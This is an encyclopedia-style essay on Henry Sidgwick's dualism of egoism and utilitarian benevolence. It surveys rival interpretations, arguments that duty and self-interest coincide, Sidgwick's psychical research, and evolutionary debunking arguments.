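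Broad adds that a conscientious person wants to act *from* a right principle, not merely in accordance with one. Suppose Bloggs believes God will more than repay him for giving up the medicine. He will then hand it over whether he is an egoist or a utilitarian, and the act will be right on either principle. But he must be acting from one principle or the other, and he will never know whether that principle is the true one.

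The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Schneewind, the philosopher C. A. J. Coady and many others with answering Broad effectively. Whether an answer can succeed depends on what Sidgwick's two principles are about. By analogy, if an employee has two managers who each tell her always to carry out his orders, she can obey both as long as their orders never conflict. But if each manager says he is the only person whose orders count, one of them must be wrong, even if their orders always agree.

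Claims 1 and 2 are like the instructions to carry out each manager's orders. They are about acts, and together they imply that the act that is best for everyone is always best for the agent too. This may well be false, but it is not self-contradictory, and an all-powerful God could make it true. The contradiction arises only when we add claim 3, which is about how the world happens to be. If the facts changed so that claim 3 was false, the contradiction would disappear, so on this reading Moore and Broad are mistaken.

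Moore is right if the principles are about ultimate ends. "My own happiness is the only thing I ought to seek for its own sake" and "universal happiness is the only thing I ought to seek for its own sake" cannot both be true, whatever rewards God provides. If I serve other people only because it will make me happy, I am treating their happiness as a means to my own. The utilitarian says this is a mistake even when it leads me to do the right thing.

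Sidgwick gives evidence for both readings. He defines a rational egoist as someone who thinks only his own pleasure and pain important, which is a claim about ends. In the concluding chapter, however, he says that a man who accepts Rational Benevolence may still hold that it is irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. This man thinks other things matter too. He could also hold, without contradicting himself, that it is irrational to sacrifice universal happiness to any other end, so long as he never has to sacrifice either. Without this more modest principle, the reconciliation Sidgwick looked for would have been useless.

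Even then, this does not completely answer Broad's objection. Sidgwick compared his principles to the axioms of arithmetic, and we would expect such axioms to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. If God does reward duty, we can still imagine a world in which he does not, and ask what Bloggs has most reason to do there. Claims 1 and 2 imply incompatible answers. Sidgwick could say that his principles apply only to the actual world, but he can hardly refuse to consider a hypothetical case when he had supported benevolence by putting a hypothetical question to the plain man. He could also follow the theologians who think that God exists necessarily, so that a world without divine justice is impossible, but that would be a much bolder hypothesis than the one he discussed.

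### A rival morality, or a theory of rationality?

Brink (1988), in *Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason*, finds Sidgwick torn between two accounts of what is in conflict, which Brink calls internalist and externalist. On the internalist account, egoism and utilitarianism are rival moral theories. On the externalist account, utilitarianism is the correct theory of morality and egoism is the correct theory of what it is rational for an individual to do. Brink thinks important parts of Sidgwick's moral psychology and theory of knowledge favour the externalist account.

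If Brink is right, Bloggs has a moral duty to give the medicine away but most reason to keep it. This is an uncomfortable result for morality but not a contradiction, because claim 1 is no longer about what Bloggs has most reason to do. Sidgwick gives this reading some support in his 1889 article, where he says it would be "paradoxical" to call his conviction about uncompensated sacrifice a moral one, although it is just as fundamental as his conviction that he ought to make such sacrifices.

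Most of the evidence counts against Brink's reading. Sidgwick held that there is only one "ought", and in the last section of the *Methods* he describes the duty to promote universal happiness as both right and "reasonable". He locates the contradiction in our intuitions of what is reasonable, and he says that it divides practical reason. On Brink's account, reason would not be divided, because it would support only egoism. Frankena (1992), in *Sidgwick and the history of ethical dualism*, quotes a passage from Sidgwick's history of ethics in which Sidgwick writes that the Greeks recognised one governing faculty, reason, while modern moralists find two, "Universal Reason and Egoistic Reason". Brink gives Sidgwick a coherent position, but it is hard to see why Sidgwick would then have feared that practical reason contradicted itself.

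In *Sidgwick and the dualism of practical reason*, Frankena (1974) suggests that Sidgwick partly misconceived his own problem by treating it as one about how interest is related to duty. His real problem was that two ethical principles he regarded as self-evident and absolute might conflict. This seems right. If one ought to be prudent, Bloggs seems to have two duties of which he can perform only one, rather than a single duty he is tempted to neglect.

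The principles are also absolute, unlike Ross's duties, which can favour different acts without contradiction because each holds only other things being equal. Orsi (2008), in *The Dualism of the Practical Reason*, accordingly denies that, for Sidgwick, egoism and utilitarianism supply only pro tanto reasons, which count in favour of an act but can be outweighed. He also denies that they supply only sufficient reasons, which make an act rational without making the alternative irrational. If Bloggs had sufficient reason to do either, he could simply choose. That may be the best view of his situation, but Sidgwick said that it would be irrational to give up one's happiness without compensation, which is much stronger than saying that one may refuse to.

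In Orsi's own account, the two principles are logically compatible but conflict as principles about what we have reason to do all things considered. This fits the reading on which the principles are about acts. They are compatible because a single act could satisfy both in every situation, but they conflict because, as far as experience shows, sometimes no act does.

McLeod (2000), in *What is Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason?*, also rejects the leading interpretations. He sees the dualism as an important early version of the view, defended more recently by Thomas Nagel and Susan Wolf, that value is fundamentally fragmented. The comparison is helpful as long as we remember that Sidgwick valued everything in units of happiness. Someone who has to choose between finishing a symphony and caring for a sick parent may find that art and family have no common measure. Sidgwick had one, so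 he could say that Jones would gain more units than Bloggs would lose. But he could not say whether Bloggs should count Jones's units equally with his own or leave them out.

### An apparent contradiction and two problems

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brink also argued that it is absurd to call two inconsistent principles self-evident. Whatever is self-evident is true, and two truths cannot contradict each other. Shaver replied that Sidgwick usually calls them only "apparently" self-evident. The last section of the *Methods* supports Shaver, since Sidgwick writes there of what he seems to perceive and of our "apparent intuitions". He was less careful in an 1889 passage that Skelton quotes, where he described the proposition behind egoism as contradicting an "equally self-evident" one.

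With Shaver's qualification, the dualism is no longer absurd. Sidgwick is reporting that two principles look equally evident to him and that he cannot find the mistake, like someone with two apparently sound proofs of opposite results. He could then agree with Broad that one of the principles must be false, as his own test of consistency requires. They would disagree about whether showing that duty and interest coincide could remove the appearance of error or would only make the error harmless.

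Orsi distinguishes a practical problem from an epistemic one. The practical problem is that when egoism and utilitarianism conflict, practical reason cannot guide us to what we ought to do all things considered. The epistemic problem is that their conflict shows that they cannot both be self-evident. Solving one problem need not solve the other. If Bloggs learned that one of the principles was false, but not which, he still would not know what to do with the medicine. If he learned instead that God would repay him for giving it to Jones, he would know what to do, but he might still wonder which principle was true.

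Orsi reads Sidgwick as thinking that only a just God could prevent the conflict and so resolve the dualism. This would solve the practical problem, provided that people knew about God's justice. It would also solve the epistemic problem if the principles concern only the choices that people actually face. But if the principles must also hold in a world without divine rewards, they would still contradict each other there, and at least one of them would be false.

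## Whether duty and self-interest can be shown to coincide

If nobody ever lost by doing their duty, the dualism would make no practical difference, whether or not its two principles contradicted each other. Moralists since Plato have tried to show that doing one's duty is always in one's interest. Sidgwick examined their arguments in Book II, chapter v, of the *Methods* and again in the concluding chapter. He found that duty and self-interest usually coincide, but that experience does not show that they always do.

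Harrison (2001) explains in *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism* that Sidgwick took the term "sanctions", meaning rewards and penalties for conduct, from Bentham, who listed four sources of them. For example, a man may drink less because he fears a hangover, a fine, his neighbours' contempt or hell. Bentham wrote for legislators, who can make theft unprofitable even if they cannot change people's motives. Sidgwick kept law and public opinion as external sanctions and added internal ones, such as remorse and the pleasure of acting well. He left divine rewards and punishments to the end of *The Methods of Ethics*. He also set aside duties to oneself, because people usually take these to be acts that promote one's own happiness anyway.

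### Law and reputation

In an orderly society, serious open crime is nearly always imprudent. Sidgwick thought that a society of rational egoists would be stable once organised, since its members would all see how much they stood to lose from disorder. But real people are not all rational egoists, and when they cause a revolution, a cool and skilful man may gain more wealth and power than he could hope for in peacetime.

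The law also fails to deter some secret crimes. Suppose a clerk can steal a sum that would bring him 10 units of happiness, and prison would reduce his happiness by 200. If the chance of discovery is 1 in 100, his expected loss from prison is only 2 units. Other wrongs break no law, or carry penalties smaller than what the wrongdoer gains.

Public opinion punishes some wrongs that the law misses. Sidgwick accepted that hardly anyone could be happy if everybody despised him, and that a tyrant who suspects his own family must be miserable. But successful usurpers seldom face universal contempt, since crowds and some historians applaud them. A wrong that nobody discovers escapes blame as well as punishment.

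Some utilitarians relied on what Sidgwick called the Principle of Reciprocity. People pay more for the services of an honest and hard-working man, enjoy his company and return his kindnesses. Sidgwick agreed that these rewards give an egoist good reason to keep his engagements and control his temper, even with servants. But the rewards depend on seeming useful to others, which is not the same as being useful. And while an egoist has reason to be considerate to people who can reward him or retaliate, he may neglect the poor and feeble unless someone more powerful takes their side.

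Opinion can even favour the wrongdoer. Sidgwick observed that many trades and professions excuse what the general public condemns, such as bribery among politicians or fraud among tradesmen. A shopkeeper who refuses to cheat when all his competitors do may lose money his family needs, and his colleagues may merely think him eccentric. Someone whose moral views are ahead of her society's is in a worse position, because both the law and her neighbours may punish her if, for example, she shelters a runaway slave. Sidgwick thought utilitarians should expect this difficulty more often than other people. Their standard requires larger sacrifices than common-sense morality, and public opinion will be against them whenever it leads them to break an accepted rule.

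### Conscience

Where law and public opinion fail to make duty coincide with self-interest, only internal sanctions could do so. Sidgwick considers a soldier, or a member of a persecuted religion, whose duty requires a certain and painful death that he could avoid with little damage to his reputation. Dying is in his interest only if remorse would make the rest of his life worthless. Sidgwick thinks it extravagant to assume this about everyone who might have such a duty. He also doubts that a good conscience compensates most people for lesser sacrifices, such as giving up a large part of the ordinary sources of happiness.

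Sidgwick argued that an egoist could still feel remorse, even though he does not think it wrong to put himself first, because moral feelings often outlast the beliefs that supported them. A man who has abandoned the beliefs of a strict upbringing may still feel uneasy about working on a Sunday. Most people who became egoists would likewise go on feeling some dislike of treachery, and they would be sensible to indulge this feeling up to a point.

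Plato defended a different claim in the *Republic*, that a virtuous man's life is happier as a whole, even though particular duties may require sacrifices. He compared a soul in which reason rules the appetites with one in which the appetites fight for control. Sidgwick answered that a rational egoist also controls his appetites, and even limits his affection for other people to what suits him. Plato would instead have to show that a life governed by conscience is happier than one governed by intelligent self-love.

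A defender of Plato might say that people get the greatest joy from virtue only if they commit to it completely. Sidgwick thought no sane man could do this while still believing that his own interest was the ultimate end. Such a man might form virtuous habits, but when virtue demanded an extreme sacrifice, he would notice what he would lose and could reconsider. To commit himself completely, he would have to stop being an egoist. Sidgwick found it quite likely that people with unusually refined moral feelings would be happier if they gave up egoism. He could not prove that this was false of everyone else, because comparisons of pleasure are so rough, but he had observed that most men care more about comfort, power, affection or their work than about their consciences.

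This is only one man's impression of his neighbours. But his opponents have to show that doing one's duty is in everyone's interest, so even a minority with weak consciences would refute them. Committing to duty is risky even for someone with refined feelings. A young doctor who devotes herself to her patients may reasonably expect a happier life than she would otherwise have, but an epidemic in her first year may then require her to face almost certain death. Staying at the hospital would be imprudent, even if her original commitment was prudent.

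### Selfishness and sympathy

Sidgwick thought that most people would be happier if they cared more about others. He believed that "there is no imprudence more flagrant than that of Selfishness", by which he meant a preoccupation with one's own happiness that leaves no room for interest in anyone else's. He thought a selfish man is quickly bored, because his pleasures lose their keenness when he is always thinking about himself. Such a man also misses the pleasure of helping people he loves who are grateful for it. But in a footnote to the first edition, which Harrison quotes, Sidgwick remarks that "some few thoroughly selfish persons" appear to be happier than most unselfish ones.

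Sympathy does not always favour duty either. A man may love one or two people so much that his life would be worthless to him if he had saved it by sacrificing them. But duty may require him to die for strangers, and his love for his wife and children then gives him a further reason to stay alive. Stronger sympathy can make the conflict worse, because nearly everyone feels far more for a few people than for mankind. Sidgwick doubted that training people to feel otherwise would make the world happier.

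Even when no one's life is at stake, the most useful life may not be the happiest for the person who lives it. A nurse who works with patients in constant pain has the satisfaction of helping, but if she can do little for them, her sympathy will make her suffer too. She might be happier teaching music to grateful children. A reformer may have to work alone for a result he will never see, or distress his own family by taking up an unpopular cause.

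Mill had hoped that education would make people so sympathetic that they no longer wanted to benefit at others' expense. Sidgwick replied that this would not show that they gained by being unselfish. Sympathy gives people pleasures and pains, but it also gives them impulses to help that may be far out of proportion to the pleasure they get from helping. A mother who gives up her career for a sick child may do so without hesitation and still end up less happy.

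Sidgwick could imagine a society in which duty always served self-interest. Everyone would agree about morality as they do about mathematics, and the law would detect and punish every offence. Alternatively, people's moral feelings might become so strong that they needed no law. He thought utilitarians should try to bring actual societies closer to this ideal, as Bentham had. An egoist, however, has to decide what to do in society as it is. Harrison adds that rewards and punishments motivate people only if they anticipate them, and that people tend to discount distant pains. Smokers may ignore a danger to their own health just as they ignore a distant famine. Many people would therefore neglect their duty even if it always served their interests.

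### What happiness studies can settle

Psychologists have since measured the link between helping others and well-being, which Sidgwick could only observe. In *Rewards of Kindness?* (2020), Bryant Hui and colleagues combined 201 samples, of 198,213 people in all, and found that people who help others more tend to report slightly greater well-being. The correlation was 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 54 of every 100 people who are more helpful than average also have above-average well-being.

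This correlation may arise partly because happy people are readier to help. Experiments avoid the problem by asking some participants, chosen at random, to perform acts of kindness. In *Happy to Help?* (2018), Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues pooled 27 such studies with 4,045 participants and found that kindness raised well-being by 0.28 of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen member of the kind group would have higher well-being than one from the comparison group about 58% of the time. So helping seems to make people a little happier, at least when it requires little sacrifice and the effects are measured soon afterwards.

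Jessie Sun, Wen Wu and Geoffrey Goodwin studied moral character more broadly in *Are Moral People Happier?* (2025). They asked people to rate the honesty, fairness and compassion of participants they knew. Their samples included 711 Chinese employees and 281 Americans whom acquaintances had nominated as unusually moral, unusually immoral or average. People with better reputations were generally happier and found more meaning in their lives. Relying on other people's ratings keeps participants from flattering themselves, but it cannot distinguish people who are good from those who only seem good, and Sidgwick's doubts about reciprocity concern this difference.

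These findings support Sidgwick's view that duty and happiness usually go together, but they cannot show that the two always do, because an average gain is compatible with large individual losses. Suppose a woman has ten duties. Nine will each make her 2 units happier, and the tenth will make her 10 units less happy. If she does all ten, she will gain 8 units, so her duties make her happier on average. But she will gain 18 if she neglects the tenth, and an egoist will advise her to do so. A survey will also miss some of the people who lost the most by doing their duty, such as soldiers who died at their posts.

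### Gauthier's argument from fair bargains

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that following some moral constraints is in a person's interest even when breaking them would bring an immediate gain. Two farmers, for example, might agree to help each other with the harvest. If both keep the agreement, each gains 6 units, and if neither does, each gains 3. If one accepts help and then refuses to return it, he gains 9 and the other gets nothing. Each farmer gains more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, so two ordinary egoists will each gain only 3 units.

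Gauthier's solution is to become a "constrained maximizer", someone who keeps fair agreements with people he expects to keep them too. A "straightforward maximizer" breaks an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Constrained maximizers would do better if everyone's character were perfectly visible, because they would cooperate only with each other, but straightforward maximizers would do better if nobody could judge anyone's character. Gauthier thought that our characters are "translucent", meaning that others can judge them imperfectly but better than by guessing.

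Suppose half the farmers are constrained. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate four times in five. A cheat who meets one of them exploits him one time in five. In all other meetings, nobody cooperates.

- A constrained farmer gains 5.4 units on average when he meets another constrained farmer and 2.4 when he meets a cheat. His overall average is 3.9.
- A cheat gains 4.2 on average when he meets a constrained farmer and 3 when he meets another cheat. His overall average is 3.6.

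Honesty therefore benefits farmers in this population, but not in every population. If constrained farmers recognised each other only three times in five and cheats fooled them three times in ten, their average would fall to 3.45, while the cheats' would rise to 3.9.

A disposition to return help may benefit a person even when a particular act of returning it does not. If a farmer with this disposition has already received help, and his neighbour is about to emigrate, he would gain by staying at home. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit rejected this principle because it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. For example, a man might take a drug that made him indifferent to pain so that a robber's threats would not work on him, but it would not follow that what he did under its influence was rational. Sidgwick's doubts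 about commitment raise a similar difficulty, since a farmer who still believes that his own interest is the ultimate end can reconsider when his turn comes to help.

Even if Gauthier is right about dispositions, his argument covers only people who have something to offer. He admitted that animals, future generations and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. Sidgwick had raised the same objection to reciprocity. Rational Benevolence requires more than fair exchange between people who can repay each other. If Jones is very ill and has nothing to trade for Bloggs's medicine, bargaining gives Bloggs no reason to give it up.

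### Green's common good

T. H. Green thought the conflict came from a mistaken idea of a person's good. In the *Prolegomena to Ethics*, he argued that people always act for some idea of their own good. His example was the biblical Esau, who sold his birthright for a meal. Green thought Esau acted because he saw himself as finding his good in satisfying his hunger, not from hunger alone. This was why Esau could hold himself responsible.

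Green's view resembles egoism, except that he denied that a person's good is pleasure. He thought that people want to realise their capacities, and that they cannot think of themselves as fully satisfied while those they care about are not. A father's idea of his own future, for example, includes his children's welfare. As people come to recognise wider communities, Green thought, they see that they share their true good with everybody. This good is above all a good character, devoted to improving human life. Nobody has less of it because someone else has more, so people do not have to compete for it.

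In lectures published after his death, Sidgwick replied that Green moved between a narrow idea of the good and a wide one. On the narrow idea, only virtue is good, and people need not compete for it. But on the wide idea, Green also counted developing artistic and intellectual abilities as part of human perfection, and doing so requires money and leisure, which are scarce. If a family can afford to educate only one of two gifted sisters, the other loses part of her good.

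Green could say that the sister who gives up her place realises herself more fully through her generosity. Perhaps she does, but he would have to show that this always makes up for the loss. If he restricts the good to virtue instead, he has to explain why virtuous people should take such trouble to provide others with education, health and comfort. He is right that many people count the welfare of their family and friends as part of their own good, but this does not extend their concern to every stranger.

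Green was also more confident than Sidgwick about religion. Schultz's *A More Reasonable Ghost* quotes Green's conviction that "all true morality must be religious" and Schneewind's explanation that Green believed a divine spirit was gradually reproducing itself in human beings. Someone who believes this can expect the goods of different people to be compatible in the end. Sidgwick wanted this assurance but did not think he was entitled to assume it.

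### Rewards after death

Religion offers the simplest reconciliation. The Stoics had claimed that a wise man is indifferent to pain and can therefore be perfectly happy on the rack. In *Hedonism and ultimate good* (1877), Sidgwick called this paradox inhuman. He thought Christianity had avoided it by moving the fullest realisation of both virtue and pleasure to another world. Christian moralists could then praise self-sacrifice without denying that it is reasonable to want to be happy.

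If an all-powerful God has promised to reward those who promote the general happiness and punish those who do not, a rational egoist needs no other reason to live as a utilitarian. Some believers appeal to revelation, but Sidgwick noted that they generally think God revealed common-sense morality, with some changes, rather than utilitarianism. He left theologians to decide whether any such revelation was genuine.

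Another argument relies on reason alone. If God acts for an end, it must be the universal good, which utilitarians take to be universal happiness. In a world under moral government, it cannot be prudent to oppose God's purpose. The obvious objection is that the world contains much misery. Sidgwick answered that even theologians who call God omnipotent admit that some things are impossible for him, such as changing the past, and that there may be as much happiness as is really possible. He added that other views of God's purpose face a similar objection, since the world contains as much vice as misery. This is a reply to those who think God has some other end, but it gives no reason to believe that God exists.

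Sidgwick then asked whether ethics could supply the missing reason. He found it as evident as any axiom of geometry that he ought to promote universal happiness, but he had no similar intuition that anyone would reward him for it. He strongly desired that virtue be rewarded, for others as well as himself, but thought this proved very little because so many human desires end in disappointment. He also judged that, in a sense, virtue *ought* to be rewarded, but he explained that this judgement was not strictly ethical and expressed only how badly practical reason needs the connection between virtue and reward if it is to be consistent.

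In a letter of about 1870 to his friend, the poet Roden Noel, Sidgwick wrote that the conflict between virtue and happiness reduced his voluntary life to hopeless anarchy, because neither self-love nor conscience would yield to the other. He could see no escape except to postulate immortality. Ten years later he was still unsure whether he believed in a moral order or merely hoped for one. McLuhan and Gauld's *Henry Sidgwick* (2020) quotes his admission that he could not "accept life on any other terms".

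### The search for evidence

Sidgwick did not want to rely on a postulate if he could find evidence. He had joined a "Ghost Society" as an undergraduate and attended his first séance with a professional medium in 1860. According to Broad's *Henry Sidgwick and Psychical Research*, Sidgwick afterwards called the medium "a complete humbug". In 1864 he and his friend Cowell experimented with automatic writing, in which the writer's hand seems to move by itself. Cowell's hand wrote elaborate excuses whenever the supposed spirit failed a test, and the two men agreed that everything it wrote could have come from their own minds.

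In the 1870s Sidgwick, his former pupil Frederic Myers, Eleanor Balfour and others investigated a series of well-known mediums. At many sittings nothing happened. At others they caught the medium cheating or had strong reason to suspect it, and when something seemed inexplicable, their precautions had always failed at some point. In 1878 Sidgwick described the investigation to Noel as "a very dreary and disappointing chapter in my life".

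Experiments in thought-transference by the physicist William Barrett revived Sidgwick's interest in psychical research. In 1882 he became the first president of the Society for Psychical Research. He held the office for eight of the society's first eleven years (Gauld, 2007, *Henry Sidgwick, Theism and Psychical Research*). He insisted that the society rule out every known cause before it accepted a new one. He warned that no single case, however good, would convince scientists, and that members would have to bury the scientists' disbelief "under a heap of facts".

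The most promising facts concerned apparitions. People reported seeing a friend or relative and later learned that the person had died at about that time. McLuhan and Gauld explain that these cases came to disappoint Sidgwick because he and his colleague Edmund Gurney thought a dying person might cause such a hallucination by telepathy, the direct influence of one mind on another. If so, the apparition came from someone who was still alive, so it was no evidence that anyone survives death.

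Telepathy remains unproven, and most scientists reject it. But because Sidgwick accepted it, he had another explanation for much of the evidence he had hoped would prove survival after death.

In his journal in 1887, Sidgwick wrote that he was drifting towards the conclusion that nobody would ever find evidence of life after death. While writing the *Methods*, he recalled, he had been inclined to agree with Kant that we must postulate immortality to harmonise duty with happiness. He had thought he might accept the postulate provisionally while he looked for evidence. He now asked whether he could accept it permanently if the search failed. If he could not, he wondered whether he had any ethical system at all, and whether he should remain a professor of ethics.

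Sidgwick continued the search. In 1889 he appealed for volunteers to carry out a census of hallucinations, which collected answers from 17,000 people. His committee estimated that about 1 in 43 apparitions of a recognised person coincided with that person's death. It calculated from the national death rate that chance alone would produce about 1 in 19,000. The committee tried to allow for people's tendency to remember coincidences and forget other hallucinations, but many of the reports described events from years before, so its estimate depended heavily on the accuracy of this correction. It took the result as further support for Gurney's conclusions about telepathy.

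In 1889 and 1890 Sidgwick also sat with Leonora Piper, an American medium. She greatly impressed his colleagues, but his own sittings produced little. By 1898 he was willing to say that there was a case for investigating the hypothesis of spirits further, but he would not accept it on the evidence of one medium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eleanor Sidgwick came to believe after his death that he had succeeded in communicating with her.

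Proof that people survive death could have removed one obstacle to believing that duty and self-interest always coincide, but it would not have been enough. Sidgwick also needed to know that people who sacrifice their happiness for others get it back. If cruel and generous people fared equally well after death, Bloggs would still lose by giving Jones the medicine.

### Accepting a hypothesis because our beliefs need it

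The *Methods* ends by asking whether we may believe that duty and interest coincide simply because our practical beliefs would otherwise contradict each other. Sidgwick says that the answer depends on how we justify our other beliefs. If physical science consists of conclusions from self-evident premises, we may demand equally firm foundations in ethics. But perhaps we accept some general truths about nature only because we are strongly disposed to believe them and our other beliefs would not cohere without them. For example, we assume that nature will follow the same laws tomorrow, though we cannot prove this from past experience without already assuming it. If we accept such assumptions in science, Sidgwick warns, it is harder to reject a similar one in ethics without opening the door to universal scepticism.

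Sidgwick did not recommend acting as if God existed while doubting it. In a footnote he considered Kant's view that we may have to regard our duties as divine commands for practical purposes, even if we cannot know that there is a God. Sidgwick said he could conceive of this state of mind only as "a momentary half-wilful irrationality". If coherence justifies the hypothesis at all, it must justify believing it.

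Mackie objects that this is "arguing back to front". There is too little independent evidence that the universe is morally governed, and our need for it to be is not evidence. A woman who has promised the same Saturday to two friends cannot conclude that one of them has cancelled just because she would otherwise have to break a promise. Mackie therefore thinks that Sidgwick's pessimism was justified and that the dualism remains unresolved.

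Sidgwick could reply that both of his principles seemed to him as certain as arithmetic, whereas experience shows only that duty and self-interest diverge in this life. If principles that seem this certain imply that the divergence is not final, perhaps we should trust them over a guess about what happens after death. This argument is better than wishful thinking, but it is only as strong as the principles. Egoism is much less certain than an axiom of arithmetic, and someone who gives it up can resolve the conflict between the principles without assuming anything about the universe.

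The comparison with science is also weaker than it looks. We rely on the regularity of nature whenever we eat bread or cross a bridge, and we could not learn from experience without assuming it. Most moral decisions do not depend on whether virtue is rewarded after death, and nothing that happens in this life could test whether it is. Sidgwick's own account weakens the comparison further. He says that the assumptions we accept about nature are ones we are strongly disposed to believe and need for coherence, but for the reward of virtue he claims only a desire and a need. His letters suggest that at times he felt something closer to belief, but many people feel no such inclination.

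Tim Mulgan thinks philosophers have been too quick to treat this part of Sidgwick's work as a curiosity. In *Sidgwick, Origen, and the reconciliation of egoism and morality* (2008), he takes Sidgwick's approach to the dualism seriously and concludes that a morality without the dualism requires less than a theistic religion, especially regarding personal immortality and freedom, although Sidgwick had feared that it required more.

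The requirements might be less demanding. Bloggs loses only a finite amount of happiness by giving away the medicine, so a finite life after death could make up for the loss. An impersonal law that matched happiness to conduct, like some versions of karma, would do as well as a divine judge. Sidgwick tried leaving God out when he looked for an intuition that duty is rewarded, but he still found none.

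A purpose in the universe would not by itself reconcile duty with self-interest. In a later book, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Purpose in the Universe* discusses, Mulgan defends the view that the cosmos has a purpose to which human beings are irrelevant. If that is true, the universe may be moving towards something good without ever compensating Bloggs. Duty and self-interest would be reconciled only if the moral order made up for every sacrifice each person makes, including those that nobody else knows about.

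## Whether evolution discredits egoism and spares benevolence

Nobody has shown that people get back everything they sacrifice, so Sidgwick's conflict remains unless we can reject one of his two principles. He found no fault in either when he reflected on them. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer look instead at how people came to believe them. They developed their argument in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), their book on Sidgwick. It has five steps:

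1. An intuition loses its support if evolution explains why people have it, and the explanation works equally well whether or not the intuition is true.
2. Evolution explains in this way why people think they have special reason to look after themselves and their relatives. Those who thought so left more descendants.
3. Evolution does not explain in this way why anyone thinks a stranger's good matters as much as their own. People who act on that thought will usually leave fewer descendants.
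4. A better explanation is that people reached this belief by reasoning. The capacity to reason evolved because it was useful in many other ways.
5. So the intuition behind egoism loses its support, and the intuition behind Rational Benevolence keeps it.

Suppose Bloggs feels that it would be irrational to give his medicine to Jones, who is in much worse pain. According to this argument, he would probably feel this even if it were false, because his ancestors survived partly by putting themselves first. So his feeling is poor evidence that giving the medicine away would be irrational. If he also thinks that Jones's relief matters as much as his own, he has no similar reason to distrust that thought.

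### Street's dilemma

The argument adapts Sharon Street's wider one in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street argues against realism, the view that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks about them. She holds that evolution has greatly influenced what we value. She suggests that if we had evolved to be more like lions, we would be more willing to accept the killing of other people's offspring. Realists must explain how this influence relates to the moral truth.

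If evolution's influence on our judgements about value has no relation to the truth about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to the truth, and most of those judgements are unjustified. A realist might reply that our ancestors survived because they could recognise moral truths, but this is a poor scientific explanation. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, which is enough to explain why people think they should care for their children, without assuming that they are right.

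Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, sets out how Street gets from this dilemma to her conclusion. She argues that realism and our evolutionary history together imply that we know nothing about value. Because she thinks we do know something about it, she rejects realism and holds that value depends on our own attitudes. Evolution may have shaped those attitudes, but on her view there is no independent truth about value that they could fail to match.

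Street's argument therefore threatens a realist's belief in benevolence as much as his belief in egoism, and it threatens neither if we give up realism. In *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Cosker-Rowland calls debunking arguments against all ethical beliefs "global" and those against only some of them "local". De Lazari-Radek and Singer need a local argument because they are realists and want to keep benevolence.

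De Lazari-Radek and Singer respond to Street's dilemma differently for different beliefs. They accept that many common-sense moral rules have no better source than their usefulness for survival, but they think we know the principle of benevolence through reason. Our ancestors did not need to understand the foundations of mathematics, but the general ability to reason that helped them survive also lets us study those foundations. They think it lets us recognise moral truths in the same way.

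### Sidgwick on the origins of moral beliefs

Charles Darwin suggested that if humans had evolved like hive bees, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick replied that this did not affect the utilitarian principle, which allows moral rules to vary with circumstances. If killing fertile daughters produced the most happiness in such a society, a utilitarian would have to approve of it.

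Sidgwick did not think a belief was unreliable merely because something had caused it. As Crisp explains, he also refused to demand proof that every belief has causes that tend to produce true beliefs. Any such proof would depend on further beliefs, which would need the same kind of proof. In the *Methods*, Sidgwick says that no theory has discredited his axioms by showing that their causes "had a tendency to make them false".

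This standard for discrediting a belief is too high. If I believe that the number of stars is even because a coin came up heads, the coin had no tendency to mislead me, but I still have no reason to trust my belief. Street needs to show only that evolution had no tendency to make our moral beliefs true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on the same weaker standard when they criticise egoism, so they cannot defend benevolence just by repeating Sidgwick's remark. They also need their claim that people reached the principle of benevolence by reasoning.

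Sidgwick did not use the remark to favour benevolence over self-interest, since he meant it to cover the axiom of Prudence too.

### Does evolution explain egoism?

In 2016 Crisp objected that natural selection would favour not egoism but something like kin altruism, a readiness to make sacrifices for relatives. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not give his life for one brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. On average, a full brother shares half of a man's genes and a first cousin an eighth, so saving either group would exactly offset the genetic loss from his death. An egoist who cared nothing for his relatives would not die for any number of them. Crisp adds that if our ancestors had cared only about themselves, it is hard to see why they would have gone through childbirth and brought up children.

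Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, points out that evolutionary explanations are comparative. Egoists might leave more descendants than utilitarians, but fewer than people who make sacrifices for their children. He imagines a man called Jack, who is too old to father more children and can help his elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. Jack will do most to pass on his genes by helping his daughter, but egoism requires him to help himself if he will gain most that way.

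Kahane distinguishes the belief that I have reason to promote my own good from two stronger beliefs. Utilitarians accept the weaker belief, since my good is part of everyone's. Evolution may well explain the stronger belief that I have reason to give my own good priority. But egoism is the belief that I have reason to promote *only* my own good. Kahane thinks evolution is more likely to explain why people reject egoism, because egoists would probably have done badly in the small, close-knit groups our distant ancestors lived in.

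Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, concede that egoism is not the principle evolution would favour, but reply that it is much closer to that principle than benevolence is. Someone who saves his own life can go on to have more children or help those he has, whereas someone who makes sacrifices for strangers usually reduces his chances of doing so. They also reject Crisp's claim that egoism requires people not to care about their children. Most parents love their children, so an egoistic parent has strong self-interested reasons to look after them.

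This reply shows that egoism and kin altruism often recommend the same acts, but the argument has to explain why people believe egoism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that they don't need an evolutionary explanation of all of egoism. On Phillips's reconstruction, egoism depends on the claim that I have a special reason to care about my own life. If evolution discredits that claim, egoism loses its main support, even if none of our ancestors were egoists. The argument would then also count against more moderate views, such as that my own happiness should count three times as much as anyone else's.

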